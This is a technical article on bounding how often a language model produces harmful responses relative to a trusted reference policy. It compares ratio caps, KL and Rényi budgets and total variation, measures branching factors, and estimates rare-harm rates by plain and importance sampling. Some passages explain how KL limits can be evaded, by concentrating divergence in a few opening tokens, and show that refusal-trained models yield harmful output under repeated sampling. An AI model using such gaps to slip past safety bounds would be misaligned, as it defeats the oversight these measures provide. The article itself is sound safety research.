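# Bounding the Probability of Harmful Language Model Outputs Relative to a Reference Policy

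## What closeness to a reference policy guarantees

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible responses to a prompt, and there are far too many responses for people to read them all in advance and find the harmful ones. One way to limit the danger is to compare the model with a source of responses that people already have reason to trust, such as an earlier model or a group of human writers. If the trusted source almost never responds harmfully to a prompt, and the model's probabilities are close enough to the source's, the model should rarely respond harmfully either.

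Developers already rely on a version of this idea. When they train a language model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for responses that score well, they usually also penalise it for moving away from the model they started with. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) wrote in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that every cutting-edge language model of the time was trained this way. How much protection the penalty gives depends on how closeness is measured. For rare harms, the standard measures can give guarantees that differ by a factor of millions.

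### Policies, responses and risk

A language model writes a response one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and samples one according to these probabilities. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens chosen. If a response has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the model produces it with probability 0.01.

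A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each response to each prompt. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy gives the probability of each action after each history of actions and observations. A language model is a policy whose actions are tokens. The reference policy, ρ, is the one whose rate of harm people know or trust. Often it is a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. The new policy, π, is the one whose safety is in question.

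For a given prompt, let the harmful set U contain every harmful response. In practice, researchers usually use another language model to judge which responses belong in U. The reference policy's risk on this prompt, q, is the sum of ρ(y) over all responses y in U, and the new policy's risk, p, is the sum of π(y) over the same responses. The aim is to find an upper limit on p in terms of q.

Very small values of p matter because models answer so many queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model answering a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, produces on average one harmful output a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculate the probability that at least one query goes wrong as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, where p₁,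 p₂, … are the risks of the separate queries. For the same million queries, this is about 63% each day. Jones, Tong and colleagues also point out that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries while deployed models process billions daily, so a model can pass its tests and still fail regularly in use.

Suppose the reference policy is very safe, with q = 10⁻⁹. If people sent it a million such prompts a day, it would respond harmfully about once every thousand days.

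### A cap on the likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a response is π(y)/ρ(y), the new policy's probability of that response divided by the reference policy's. A ratio cap M is an upper limit on this ratio that holds for every response. Its consequence takes one line:

p = Σ π(y) ≤ Σ M·ρ(y) = M·q, with both sums over the responses in U.

With q = 10⁻⁹, a cap of e (about 2.7) allows a risk of about 3×10⁻⁹, or about one harmful response a year at a million prompts a day. A cap of e¹⁰ (about 22,000) allows a risk of about 2×10⁻⁵, or about 22 harmful responses a day. A cap of e²⁰ allows a risk of 0.49, so the reference policy's good record then guarantees very little.

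The derivation uses no property of U, so the bound holds for every set of responses, including those whose harms nobody has thought to list. It also extends from yes-or-no harms to graded ones. *A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage* (2022) gives the general result that the largest likelihood ratio between two distributions equals the largest factor by which the expected value of any non-negative quantity can grow from one to the other. If the likelihood ratio is capped at M, the expected damage from a response, measured in money, is therefore at most M times the reference policy's.

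### A budget for KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over responses drawn from the new policy:

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y)·ln(π(y)/ρ(y)), with the sum over all responses.

KL divergence is an average log-probability ratio, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A KL budget k is an upper limit on this average. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning encourages this kind of closeness to the reference policy.

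To get from a KL budget to a limit on p, forget everything about a response except whether it falls in U. A theorem called the data-processing inequality, for which *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) is a standard reference, guarantees that discarding information in this way never increases the divergence between two distributions. Here one can check it directly. Among the new policy's harmful responses, the average of ln(π(y)/ρ(y)) is at least ln(p/q), because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average (apply this to the inverted ratio ρ/π, whose average within U is at most q/p). The harmful responses therefore contribute at least p·ln(p/q) to the KL divergence. The same reasoning for the harmless ones gives the other term:

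p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ k.

*Certified Task-Conditioned Active Observability* (2026) applies this step to the entire history of an agent that chooses its observations, so the response need not be a single piece of text. When p exceeds q, the left side increases with p, so the inequality sets a maximum value for p. This maximum has no simple formula, but a computer can find it by bisection, which *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) recommends for inverting the same function.

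A simpler and slightly weaker form is easier to read. Expanding the logarithms turns the left side into p·ln(1/q) + (1 − p)·ln(1/(1 − q)) − H(p), where H(p) = −p·ln p − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event and never exceeds ln 2. The middle term is never negative, so one can drop it, which leaves

p ≤ (k + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

This limit on p depends on the reference policy's risk, q, only through its logarithm. Reducing q a thousandfold, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹², raises ln(1/q) from 20.7 to 27.6 and so lowers the limit by only a quarter.

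For q = 10⁻⁹, the exact inequality limits p to about 0.06 at a budget of 1 nat, 0.52 at 10 nats and 0.97 at 20 nats. Above 20.7 nats, the budget no longer constrains p. Even at 1 nat, a model receiving a million prompts a day could produce about 59,000 harmful responses daily, while the reference policy would average one in nearly three years.

A simple policy reaches these numbers exactly, so a tighter proof could not improve them. This policy multiplies the reference probability of every response in U by p/q, and that of every other response by (1 − p)/(1 − q). The result is a proper policy with risk p, and because its likelihood ratio takes only these two values, its KL divergence equals the left side of the inequality. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, use the same kind of reweighting in a general setting, where the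 worst case multiplies the original probabilities by an exponential of the cost. They also warn that the classical bounds from KL divergence are not useful for rare events, where the relative error in the probability matters rather than the absolute error.

### Why an average permits what a cap forbids

With a budget of 1 nat and p = 0.059, the two-valued policy makes each harmful response about 59 million times more likely than it is under the reference policy. The logarithm of that ratio is 17.9, but it counts only in the 5.9% of cases where a harmful response occurs. In the other 94.1%, the logarithm is slightly below zero, so the average is 1. A cap of e on the ratio would rule this policy out, because any one of its harmful responses exceeds the cap.

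A ratio cap of eᵏ always implies a KL budget of k, because if no log-ratio exceeds k, the average cannot either. The Rényi divergences are a family of measures between the average and the maximum, with a parameter called the order. Order 1 is the KL divergence, and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio. The divergence never falls as the order rises, a fact that *Relative Entropy via Distribution of Observables* (2022) uses. Order 2 is the logarithm of the average ratio, whereas KL divergence is the average of the logarithm, so an occasional huge ratio raises the order-2 divergence much more. Atar and colleagues derive a bound on the probability of any event for every order above 1. When the order-2 divergence is at most k, the bound is p ≤ √(q·eᵏ).

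| Limit on closeness, with q = 10⁻⁹ | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio cap of eᵏ | 3×10⁻⁹ | 2×10⁻⁵ | 0.49 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 at most k | 5×10⁻⁵ | 0.005 | 0.70 |
| KL divergence at most k | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.97 |

A small enough KL budget would protect, but to keep p below one in a million in the example, it would have to be about six millionths of a nat for the whole response. That would leave the model almost unchanged, because useful changes also require divergence. The same inequality holds when U is a set of correct answers. *Mining or Synthesis* (2026), a work on training models to solve mathematics problems, uses it to show how far a policy must move before it reliably solves a problem that it used to solve only once in N attempts. Raising the chance of a correct answer from one in sixteen to nine in ten takes at least 2.2 nats. If a developer allowed 2.2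 nats on every prompt, a prompt with q = 10⁻⁹ could reach a risk of 12%. A ratio cap of 14.4 allows the same improvement in mathematics and holds the risk to 1.4×10⁻⁸. On this comparison the cap is much better, at least where the useful behaviour is already fairly common under the reference policy. If the useful behaviour also has a probability of one in a billion under that policy, the cap limits it as tightly as it limits the harm.

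### Total variation

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any one set of responses. If this distance is at most c, then p ≤ q + c, because U is one of those sets. This bound is nearly useless for rare harms, because with c = 0.01 the new policy may respond harmfully one time in a hundred, even if the reference policy's risk is 10⁻⁹ or zero. By contrast, a ratio cap or a finite KL budget ensures that the new policy cannot give any response that is impossible for the reference policy.

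Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result against using total variation as the constraint. An optimiser that maximises expected score within a total variation limit raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for the score, even when the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. If the score is flawed and the highest-scoring actions are harmful, the optimiser raises their total probability as far as the limit allows.

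Discussions of KL penalties nevertheless often use total variation, through Pinsker's inequality, which states that a KL divergence of k implies a total variation distance of at most √(k/2). For rare events, the resulting bound on p is much looser than the one from the exact inequality. At 1 nat it is about 0.71, compared with 0.06 from the exact inequality, and from 2 nats upwards Pinsker's inequality gives no limit.

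### Counting over the whole response

All of these limits apply to complete responses, but training software commonly reports divergence per token. Likelihood ratios multiply along a response, so a cap of 1.01 on each token permits a ratio of about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens. Cohen and colleagues note that the KL divergence over a whole episode equals the expected sum of the divergences at each step. At 0.01 nats per token, the divergence therefore reaches 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which is enough for a risk of 0.52 in the example.

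A policy can concentrate nearly all of its divergence from the reference policy in a few opening tokens that commit the response to a harmful course. It can then copy the reference policy's continuation of that opening, which adds no divergence. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to think in terms of total divergence, and in their experiments they allow 10 and 20 nats for an entire episode.

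In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model with a KL penalty and logged an average KL below about 0.0019 per token. Responses averaged roughly 750 to 790 tokens, so the total KL per response could be as much as 1.5 nats. With that total, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the rate of unsafe responses only to 87 percentage points. Using the per-token figure instead would wrongly give a limit of 3 points. The unsafe rate hardly moved, from 15.4% to 15.3%, but the KL bound did not guarantee so small a change.

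Even the 87 points would be too generous a reading. Latif and colleagues explain that their logged figure is a diagnostic, not an unbiased estimate of the divergence, because the training software drew tokens from an altered version of the model's distribution. They also computed the penalty with a safety instruction in front of every prompt but tested the model without it, and a KL bound covers only the prompts and context for which it was established. Averaging over prompts also leaves individual prompts loosely bounded, since one in a thousand can have a thousand times the average divergence.

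The reference policy must also stay fixed. Some training methods limit only the distance between each version of a model and the previous one, which does not bound the distance from the original. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), on adapting robot policies, gives an example with bell-shaped distributions that shift by the same amount at every update. The divergence between neighbouring versions stays constant, while the divergence from the starting point grows with the square of the number of updates. If each update adds a shift of 0.01 nats from the previous version, the divergence from the starting point after 100 updates is 100 nats.

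### How q is known and how closeness is enforced

Anyone who applies these inequalities to an actual model has to explain how they know q and what keeps the new policy close to the reference policy.

The value of q is hard to establish because it is small. At q = 10⁻⁹, plain sampling would need around a billion responses to find a single harmful one, and researchers who measure rates of harm in existing models often find rates far higher than 10⁻⁹. People can also trust the reference policy because they trust the people whose writing it learned from, but q must still be the learned model's risk, not the writers'. If the model imitates the writers imperfectly, a KL budget against it can allow behaviour that they would never show.

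A cap on the likelihood ratio is easier to enforce than a limit on KL divergence. Anyone who can run both models can compute a response's ratio before releasing it and withhold the response if the ratio is too high, though this takes extra computation and leaves some prompts unanswered. KL divergence is an average over responses that mostly never appear, so one can only estimate it from samples or build the limit into the way the model generates text. The estimates are noisy. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) notes that the log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, with a variance that grows with its length. Samples can also miss the harmful responses. A policy can raise the probability of harm from 10⁻⁹ to one in a thousand with a KL divergence of only 0.013 nats, and a sample of 500 of its responses would contain no harmful one about 60% of the time.

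## How much of the response space a language model uses

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000²⁰⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses that are 200 tokens long, or roughly 150 English words. Five hundred responses are a tiny fraction of that number. Most of the possible responses are gibberish with almost no probability, and the ones people see come from a far smaller part of the space.

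A model can put nearly all its probability on a tiny share of the possible responses and still respond harmfully once in a million times, or every time. Researchers have measured how narrow this range is, but their measurements give little support to the conclusion that such a model must be safe, or at least easy to check.

### Entropy and the effective number of responses

The entropy of a distribution measures how uncertain its outcome is. For the next token it is

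H = −Σ p(v)·ln p(v), with the sum over every token v in the vocabulary.

The entropy H of a distribution over tokens is the average of −ln p over tokens drawn from it, where p is the token's probability. If one token is certain, the entropy is zero. An even choice among n tokens has an entropy of ln n, so eᴴ measures the effective number of choices. A model that gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 has an entropy of 0.325 nats, or about 1.4 effective choices.

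The entropy of a whole response is the sum of the entropies at each step, each averaged over the texts the model might have written up to that step. The branching factor, B, is the exponential of the average entropy per token. A response of N tokens then has Bᴺ effective possibilities, the number of endpoints in a tree that splits into B equal branches at each of N steps.

Suppose B is 2 throughout a 200-token response. Then there are 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, effective responses. If B is 1.2, there are about 7×10¹⁵. Both are tiny fractions of the 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible responses, but even the smaller number is too large to check exhaustively, since a computer judging a million responses a second would need more than 200 years for a single prompt.

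### The typical set

The effective number comes from an idea of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. According to TU Berlin's *The Asymptotic Equipartition Property (AEP)*, Shannon noticed in 1948 that long sequences from a random source fall into two classes. The typical set contains about eᴺᴴ sequences, all roughly equally likely. The remaining sequences are far more numerous, but their total probability is negligible.

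A model with only two tokens shows how this happens. Suppose it writes 200 tokens, each time choosing a common token with probability 0.9 and a rare one with probability 0.1. About 95% of its responses contain between 12 and 28 rare tokens. Some 10³⁴ strings fit that description, out of 1.6×10⁶⁰, so 95% of the probability lies on about one string in 10²⁶. (Bᴺ is about 10²⁸ here, which makes it only a rough guide to the size of the set at this length.)

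The most likely response repeats the common token 200 times, and its probability is 7×10⁻¹⁰. A response with 20 rare tokens is about 10¹⁹ times less likely, but there are 10²⁷ such responses, so the model nearly always produces one with roughly 20 rare tokens. Typical responses are therefore defined by entropy rather than by highest probability. A response y is typical, for a chosen tolerance ε, if −ln p(y)/N is within ε of the average entropy per token.

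### Equipartition without stationarity

Information theorists call Shannon's result the asymptotic equipartition property. Its simplest version applies to independent tokens, and the standard version applies to stationary sources, whose statistics stay the same along the sequence. Language models fit neither description, because the probabilities of the next token depend on all the text so far, and the statistics can change within a response, such as when it moves from an apology to a block of code.

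Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved a version that covers language models. It compares two averages over the same text. The log-perplexity is the average of −log p for the tokens the model sampled. The empirical entropy is the average entropy of the distributions it sampled them from. For any ε above zero, the probability that the two averages differ by more than ε goes to zero as the text grows.

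Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, give a short proof. For step t, let

Zₜ = −ln p(yₜ) − Hₜ,

where yₜ is the chosen token and Hₜ is the entropy of the distribution at that step. Whatever text came before, the average of Zₜ is zero, because entropy is by definition the average of −ln p. Knowing an earlier deviation therefore leaves the average of a later one at zero, which makes the deviations uncorrelated. The variance of their sum is then the sum of their variances. If each variance is at most C, the average deviation over N tokens has a variance of at most C/N, and Chebyshev's inequality, a standard limit on large deviations, gives

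P(|average deviation| ≥ ε) ≤ C/(N·ε²).

The proof does not assume stationarity, so the distributions at different steps need not resemble each other. It does require a finite C, which Mudireddy and colleagues get by assuming that every token probability is either zero or above some floor, such as 10⁻¹⁰. Yang and colleagues argue that the limited numerical precision of language models has the same effect.

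The drawback of dropping stationarity is that the empirical entropy depends on the text. For example, a model might respond with random digits half the time and a memorised nursery rhyme the other half. The digits have high entropy and the rhyme has almost none, but both responses are typical because the definition compares each text with the model's uncertainty while writing that text.

The proof also gives a very slow rate of convergence. If log-probabilities are at most 32 in magnitude, one of the values Yang and colleagues mention, their bound on C is 64² = 4,096. The inequality then guarantees a gap below 0.1 nats with 95% probability only after about eight million tokens.

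Mudireddy and colleagues offer a sharper estimate. They compute a standard deviation from the distributions along the text and argue that the gap exceeds α standard deviations with probability at most 1/α². Their derivation treats the tokens as if they were independent, based on an informal argument they call the Indifference Principle, which they plan to develop fully in later work. The estimate fails for some models. For example, a model could keep choosing between a likely and an unlikely token until the gap reaches three standard deviations, and then write only tokens that have probability 1. Given enough tokens, nearly all of its responses would end with a gap of at least three standard deviations, whereas under the estimate at most one in nine should.

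For ordinary models, experiments suggest that the two averages agree much sooner than the proof requires. Mudireddy and colleagues generated long texts with GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, sampling each token from the 100 most likely. The log-perplexity stayed within two standard deviations of the empirical entropy in every case they plotted. A follow-up, *Experimental Studies Demonstrating the Application of Asymptotic Equipartition Properties to Generative AI* (Mudireddy and Johnson-Eversoll, 2026), covered 583 generations from Llama 3.1 and Gemma models, some longer than 15,000 tokens. The averages again agreed to within two standard deviations on long texts. Mudireddy and Johnson-Eversoll describe this result in terms close to the theorem's, as convergence of log-perplexity to entropy in text that the model generated itself.

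A text's log-perplexity can be far from the model's entropy when the model did not generate the text. When Mudireddy and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to score a magazine article and a text written by ChatGPT, the log-perplexity was several standard deviations above the entropy. For excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, which the model had memorised, it was several standard deviations below. The model's average entropy on the *Alice* excerpt was only 0.11 bits per token (about 0.08 nats). It would still be unlikely to reproduce a long excerpt word for word, because even with a 99% chance of matching each token, a random sample can be expected to diverge after about 100 tokens.

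### The typical set as a share of grammatical text

Mudireddy and colleagues also argue that the typical set is a vanishing share of all grammatical text. They write the number of grammatical texts of n tokens as 2 to the power n·h_max, where h_max is the entropy per token, in bits, of an imaginary model that generates each of those texts with equal probability. They assume that a real model's empirical entropy is below h_max by at least a fixed gap, Δh, on every sufficiently long text.

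A typical text has a probability of about 2^(−n·h), where h is its empirical entropy. Since h is below h_max − Δh, this probability is more than 2^(−n(h_max − Δh)). Probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so there are fewer than 2^(n(h_max − Δh)) typical texts. Dividing by the number of grammatical texts gives a share of less than about 2^(−n·Δh). If Δh is one bit and the text is 200 tokens long, this bound is about 6×10⁻⁶¹.

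All of the shrinkage comes from Δh, which Mudireddy and colleagues assume but do not measure. The gap must hold on every long text and must not shrink per token as the texts grow. This is a stronger requirement than they describe, which is only that a model favour some sentences over others. For example, a model that strongly favoured one opening sentence and then chose evenly among all continuations would not satisfy the assumption.

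The argument also compares the sizes of two sets without showing that one lies inside the other. Mudireddy and colleagues found that very long generated texts can obey the theorem and still be repetitive and ungrammatical, so a typical text is not necessarily grammatical, sensible or harmless.

### Measured branching factors

Yang and colleagues measured how concentrated actual models are. They compared base models from Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3 families with aligned versions, which developers had trained further to follow instructions and to match human preferences. The prompts came from several kinds of task:

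- exam questions with multiple-choice answers
- writing on a topic while avoiding banned words
- news articles and stories to continue
- strings of random tokens

For each prompt, they sampled 50 responses. For short responses, they averaged the exact entropy of the next-token distribution at each step. Computing every entropy takes too much memory for long responses, so they relied on the equipartition result and used the average −ln p of the chosen tokens instead. They averaged these values over the 50 responses, took the exponential to get B for the prompt, and then averaged B over prompts. They recommend switching methods at a response length between 20 and 50 tokens, because the two averages were close by then in their tests with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

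The base models' branching factors (B) were usually two to five times those of the aligned models. At the start of a response they could be ten times as large, at about 12 compared with about 1.2. Alignment training affected B more than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt did. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-4B and, more weakly, in OLMo-2.

They also measured how much each stage of training narrows the distribution in one publicly released series of models. On the story-writing task, B was 4.05 before alignment training, 2.35 after training on example responses, and 2.17 after training on preferences with either of two methods. If each value held for 200 tokens, the effective number of stories would drop from about 10¹²¹ to 10⁷⁴ and then to 10⁶⁷. Training would have removed all but one in 10⁵⁴ of the effective stories, but far more would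 remain than anyone could check.

The relative contribution of each stage can vary between models. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, training on examples reduced B by 42% and preference training reduced it by 21%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the reductions were 15% and 26%.

Across many responses, B also tends to fall as a response goes on, as each choice narrows what can plausibly follow, though it can rise from one token to the next. Yang and colleagues saw this tendency even after prompts of meaningless, random tokens.

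The absolute figures are lower bounds, because a small sample misses rare continuations. The estimated entropy kept rising as the number of samples increased from 4 to 64. The figures also depend on how a model's vocabulary divides text into tokens, so the ratio between a base model and its own aligned version is more reliable than a comparison between model families. B is an average, so it doesn't show where the choices occur. Two even two-way choices in a row give B = 2, and so does an even four-way choice followed by a token that is certain.

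Both research groups used open-weight models, whose token probabilities they could read directly. These models had at most 70 billion parameters and were well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so their branching factors may not apply to those systems.

### How a few tokens redirect a response

To find out why B falls along a response, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of the model's own text with random tokens and let the model continue. B jumped at the end of the random passage, then generally fell again as the model added text. Base and aligned models both behaved this way, so the decline seems to come from a model building on its own text. Alignment training lowers B and makes its early fall steeper.

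A second experiment imitated an agent at work. The model received a task, a plan and a message about what had just happened. B was higher when the message reported that part of the plan had failed, or contained only random characters, than when it reported normal progress. The effect was largest in the less heavily aligned models and sometimes close to zero in the most heavily aligned ones. A branching factor measured on ordinary prompts can therefore understate how widely a model's behaviour varies when something unexpected happens. This matters because people trying to provoke harmful responses often use unusual prompts.

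Yang and colleagues also tested how little text it takes to narrow a base model's distribution. The base version of Llama-3-70B wrote most of each response, but wherever its most likely next token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word. Most of these substitutions came early in the response, and B then fell quickly on general instructions and more slowly on exam questions. They take this as evidence that the base model can already produce continuations along which its distribution is narrow, and that alignment training steers it toward them through openings such as "Sure".

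If that is right, a few tokens can determine the direction of a response, which is then unlikely to change because the model has few probable continuations. This applies equally to harmful responses.

### What truncated sampling removes

Yang and colleagues used top-p sampling with p = 0.9, a common way of avoiding unlikely tokens, instead of sampling from the models' full distributions. At each step, this method selects tokens from most to least likely until their total probability reaches at least 0.9. It discards the rest and rescales the probabilities of the selected tokens to sum to one.

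Developers truncate because sampling unlikely tokens makes responses worse. Yang and colleagues tested this on science and mathematics questions at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged before truncation. Truncating with top-p at 0.9 raised the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 37% to 47%, but raised that of Llama-3-70B-Instruct only from 75.9% to 77.5%.

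The probability of choosing a discarded token at least once grows with the length of the response. If truncation removed exactly 2% of the probability at each step, an untruncated model would choose at least one discarded token in more than 98% of 200-token responses. The measured branching factors therefore describe the truncated policy and contain no information about harmful responses that begin with a discarded token.

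Truncation does guarantee that a response has a probability of exactly zero if it needs a discarded token at any step. Suppose a model begins its response to a dangerous request with a refusal 92% of the time and with "Sure" 8% of the time. The refusal alone passes the 0.9 threshold, so the software discards "Sure". If the split were 88% to 12%, the software would keep both openings, and the model would still begin with "Sure" 12% of the time.

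A harmful response can also be rare without containing any unlikely token. Suppose it depends on ten successive choices, each with a probability of 0.25 against 0.75 for the harmless alternative. Its probability is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps both tokens at every step, because 0.75 is below the threshold, so the risk doesn't change. If the harmless alternative had a probability of 0.65 and nonsense tokens shared the other 0.10, truncation would remove the nonsense tokens and raise the harmful token's probability to 0.25/0.9 = 0.28, which would nearly triple the risk over ten steps.

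Truncation can multiply the probability of a surviving token by up to 1/0.9 at each step. If the full model is the reference policy and the truncated model is the new one, the likelihood ratio for a 200-token response is capped at (1/0.9)²⁰⁰, or about 1.4×10⁹. With a reference risk of q = 10⁻⁹, this cap bounds the new policy's risk at about 1.4, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

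### From concentration to safety

Even without truncation, a branching factor would provide almost no information about rare harms. The entropy of a response is the sum of three parts: the entropy of whether it is harmful, the entropy among harmful responses weighted by their probability p, and the entropy among harmless responses weighted by 1 − p. With p = 10⁻⁶, the first part is 0.000015 nats. The second is at most 10⁻⁶ × 200 × ln(100,000), or 0.0023 nats, even if harmful responses were spread evenly over all possible strings.

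Adding such a harmful set to a harmless model with B = 1.2 would therefore raise B by less than 0.00002, far less than the variation of about 0.01 that Yang and colleagues found when they re-estimated branching factors from resampled data in one experiment. Even a harmful set with a probability of 1% would be hard to detect from B, because it would raise B only to 1.2003 if the harmful responses were about as varied as the others. Yang and colleagues give a similar example, in which one token has a probability of 0.99 and another, with a probability of 0.01, leads to a completely different continuation. The branching factor of that step is close to 1.

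The typical set also does not exclude rare harms. Suppose a harmful response opens with a token of probability 10⁻⁶, after which the model continues as it usually would. The opening adds about 13.8 nats to −ln p for the whole response. Over 200 tokens, that is 0.07 nats per token, so with a tolerance of 0.1 the response can easily count as typical. The effect shrinks as the response gets longer, falling to 0.014 nats per token over 1,000 tokens.

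The theorem is not a practical way to rule out harm by showing that every typical response is harmless and then bounding the probability of all the rest. There are too many typical responses to check, and the bound is far too weak. With C = 4,096 and a tolerance of 0.1 nats, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the probability of an atypical response is at most 10⁻⁹ only when responses are at least about 4×10¹⁴ tokens long.

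On some prompts, harmful responses are not rare. The small reasoning model that Latif and colleagues tested responded unsafely about 15% of the time, and repeated sampling also turns up harmful responses to prompts that a model usually refuses. If a model complies with a dangerous request almost every time, in almost the same words, its branching factor and its probability of a harmful response on that prompt are both close to 1. A low B means that the model's behaviour is predictable, but someone still has to check whether that behaviour is harmful.

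Concentration is also a property of a single policy, whereas a ratio cap or a KL budget compares two. Mudireddy and Johnson-Eversoll scored texts from one model with another in 444 comparisons. For each, they computed the cross-entropy, which is the average −log₂ of the second model's probabilities for tokens drawn from the first model's distributions. The cross-entropy averaged 4.1 bits per token and ranged from 0.7 to 8.3. The log-perplexity was often several standard deviations above the second model's own entropy, even between the Gemma models with 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. Small differences per token can produce a large likelihood ratio over a whole response. If −log₂ p for a 200-token response averages 0.1 bits per token more under the reference policy than under the new policy, the likelihood ratio is 2²⁰, about a million, and both policies can still have a branching factor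 of 1.2.

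## Measuring how often a model produces harm

A ratio cap or a KL budget is useful only if we know q, the probability that the reference policy produces a harmful response to the same prompt. We can estimate q by sampling responses from the reference policy and counting the harmful ones, but this takes too much compute when harm is rare. Most methods that use less compute give an estimate of q or a lower limit on it, but a relative bound requires an upper limit.

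### Plain sampling

If each response is harmful with probability q, then n independent responses are all harmless with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, or about e^(−nq). This falls to 5% when nq is about 3, so n harmless responses give 95% confidence that q is at most about 3/n. Certifying that q is at most 10⁻⁹ takes about three billion harmless responses to a single prompt, or 600 billion tokens at 200 tokens per response. Even a model with a risk of exactly 10⁻⁹ has a 95% chance of failing this test by producing at least one harmful response.

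When some of the responses are harmful, statisticians often use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, to estimate q, the probability of a harmful response. If x of n responses are harmful, the lower limit is the value of q at which x or more harmful responses would occur with a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is the value at which x or fewer would occur with that same probability. For example, ten harmful responses in 10,000 give an estimate of 10⁻³ and an interval from 4.8×10⁻⁴ to 1.8×10⁻³. Whatever the true q, at least 95% of intervals built this way contain it.

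If none of the n responses is harmful, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. This is higher than the one-sided limit of about 3/n because half of the two-sided interval's 5% chance of error is assigned to the lower limit.

Using the one-sided figure, ten thousand harmless responses thus limit q to about 3×10⁻⁴. With a ratio cap of e, the new policy's risk is then at most about 8×10⁻⁴. For a million such prompts a day, that would allow up to about 800 harmful responses.

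### Models that usually refuse

Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 responses per request, at temperature 1, from each of five open-weight models that their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. The 313 requests came from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, and contained no tricks for getting around refusals. Another language model, fine-tuned as a judge, scored each response on a five-step scale from 0 to 1, and responses that scored 0.75 or more counted as harmful. For comparison, the researchers also generated one greedy response to each request, always taking the most likely next token.

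| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe when judged by their greedy responses, but they differ by ten percentage points under repeated sampling. Repeated sampling also shows that a refusal is often only the most likely of several possible responses.

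The right-hand column depends heavily on the judge. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests, even if the model never responded harmfully. Olmo-3-7B's figure is much lower, which suggests that the judge wrongly flagged fewer than one in 10,000 of that model's harmless responses, but the rate could differ for other models.

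### Importance sampling

Plain sampling spends nearly all of its effort on harmless responses. Importance sampling draws from another policy, g, that responds harmfully more often, and then corrects for the difference. Let h(y) be 1 if response y is harmful and 0 if it is not. Then

q = Σ ρ(y)·h(y) = Σ g(y)·[ρ(y)/g(y)]·h(y), with both sums over all responses.

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from g. It can be estimated by drawing k responses from g, giving each harmful response y the weight ρ(y)/g(y) and each harmless one zero, and averaging the weights. The expected value of this estimate equals q as long as g can produce every harmful response that ρ can.

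Suppose a model has two harmful responses to a prompt, A with probability 8×10⁻⁵ and B with probability 2×10⁻⁵, so the total probability of harm is q = 10⁻⁴. Another policy, g, produces A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.2. The weight of A is 8×10⁻⁵/0.3, or about 2.7×10⁻⁴, and the weight of B is 2×10⁻⁵/0.2 = 10⁻⁴. If ten draws from g contain A three times and B twice, the weights add up to 10⁻³, and dividing by ten gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴. Sampling from the model itself produces one harmful response per 10,000 draws on average. With 100 draws from g, the standard error is about 12% of q. Sampling from the model takes about 750,000 draws to reach the same precision.

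The best possible g produces only harmful responses, in the same relative proportions as the model does. Every weight then equals q, so a single draw gives q exactly. Nobody can sample from this policy directly, because that would require knowing which responses are harmful and how likely each one is.

Angell and colleagues approximated it with an altered version of each model that was more likely to respond harmfully. A stronger alteration produces more harmful responses but makes the weights more uneven, which increases the error. They therefore kept the altered version close to the original, partly by blending the two models' token probabilities. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

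The method's estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a risk of around 10⁻⁴. The method also worked for invented facts and excessive agreement with the user, and its advantage was larger for rarer behaviours.

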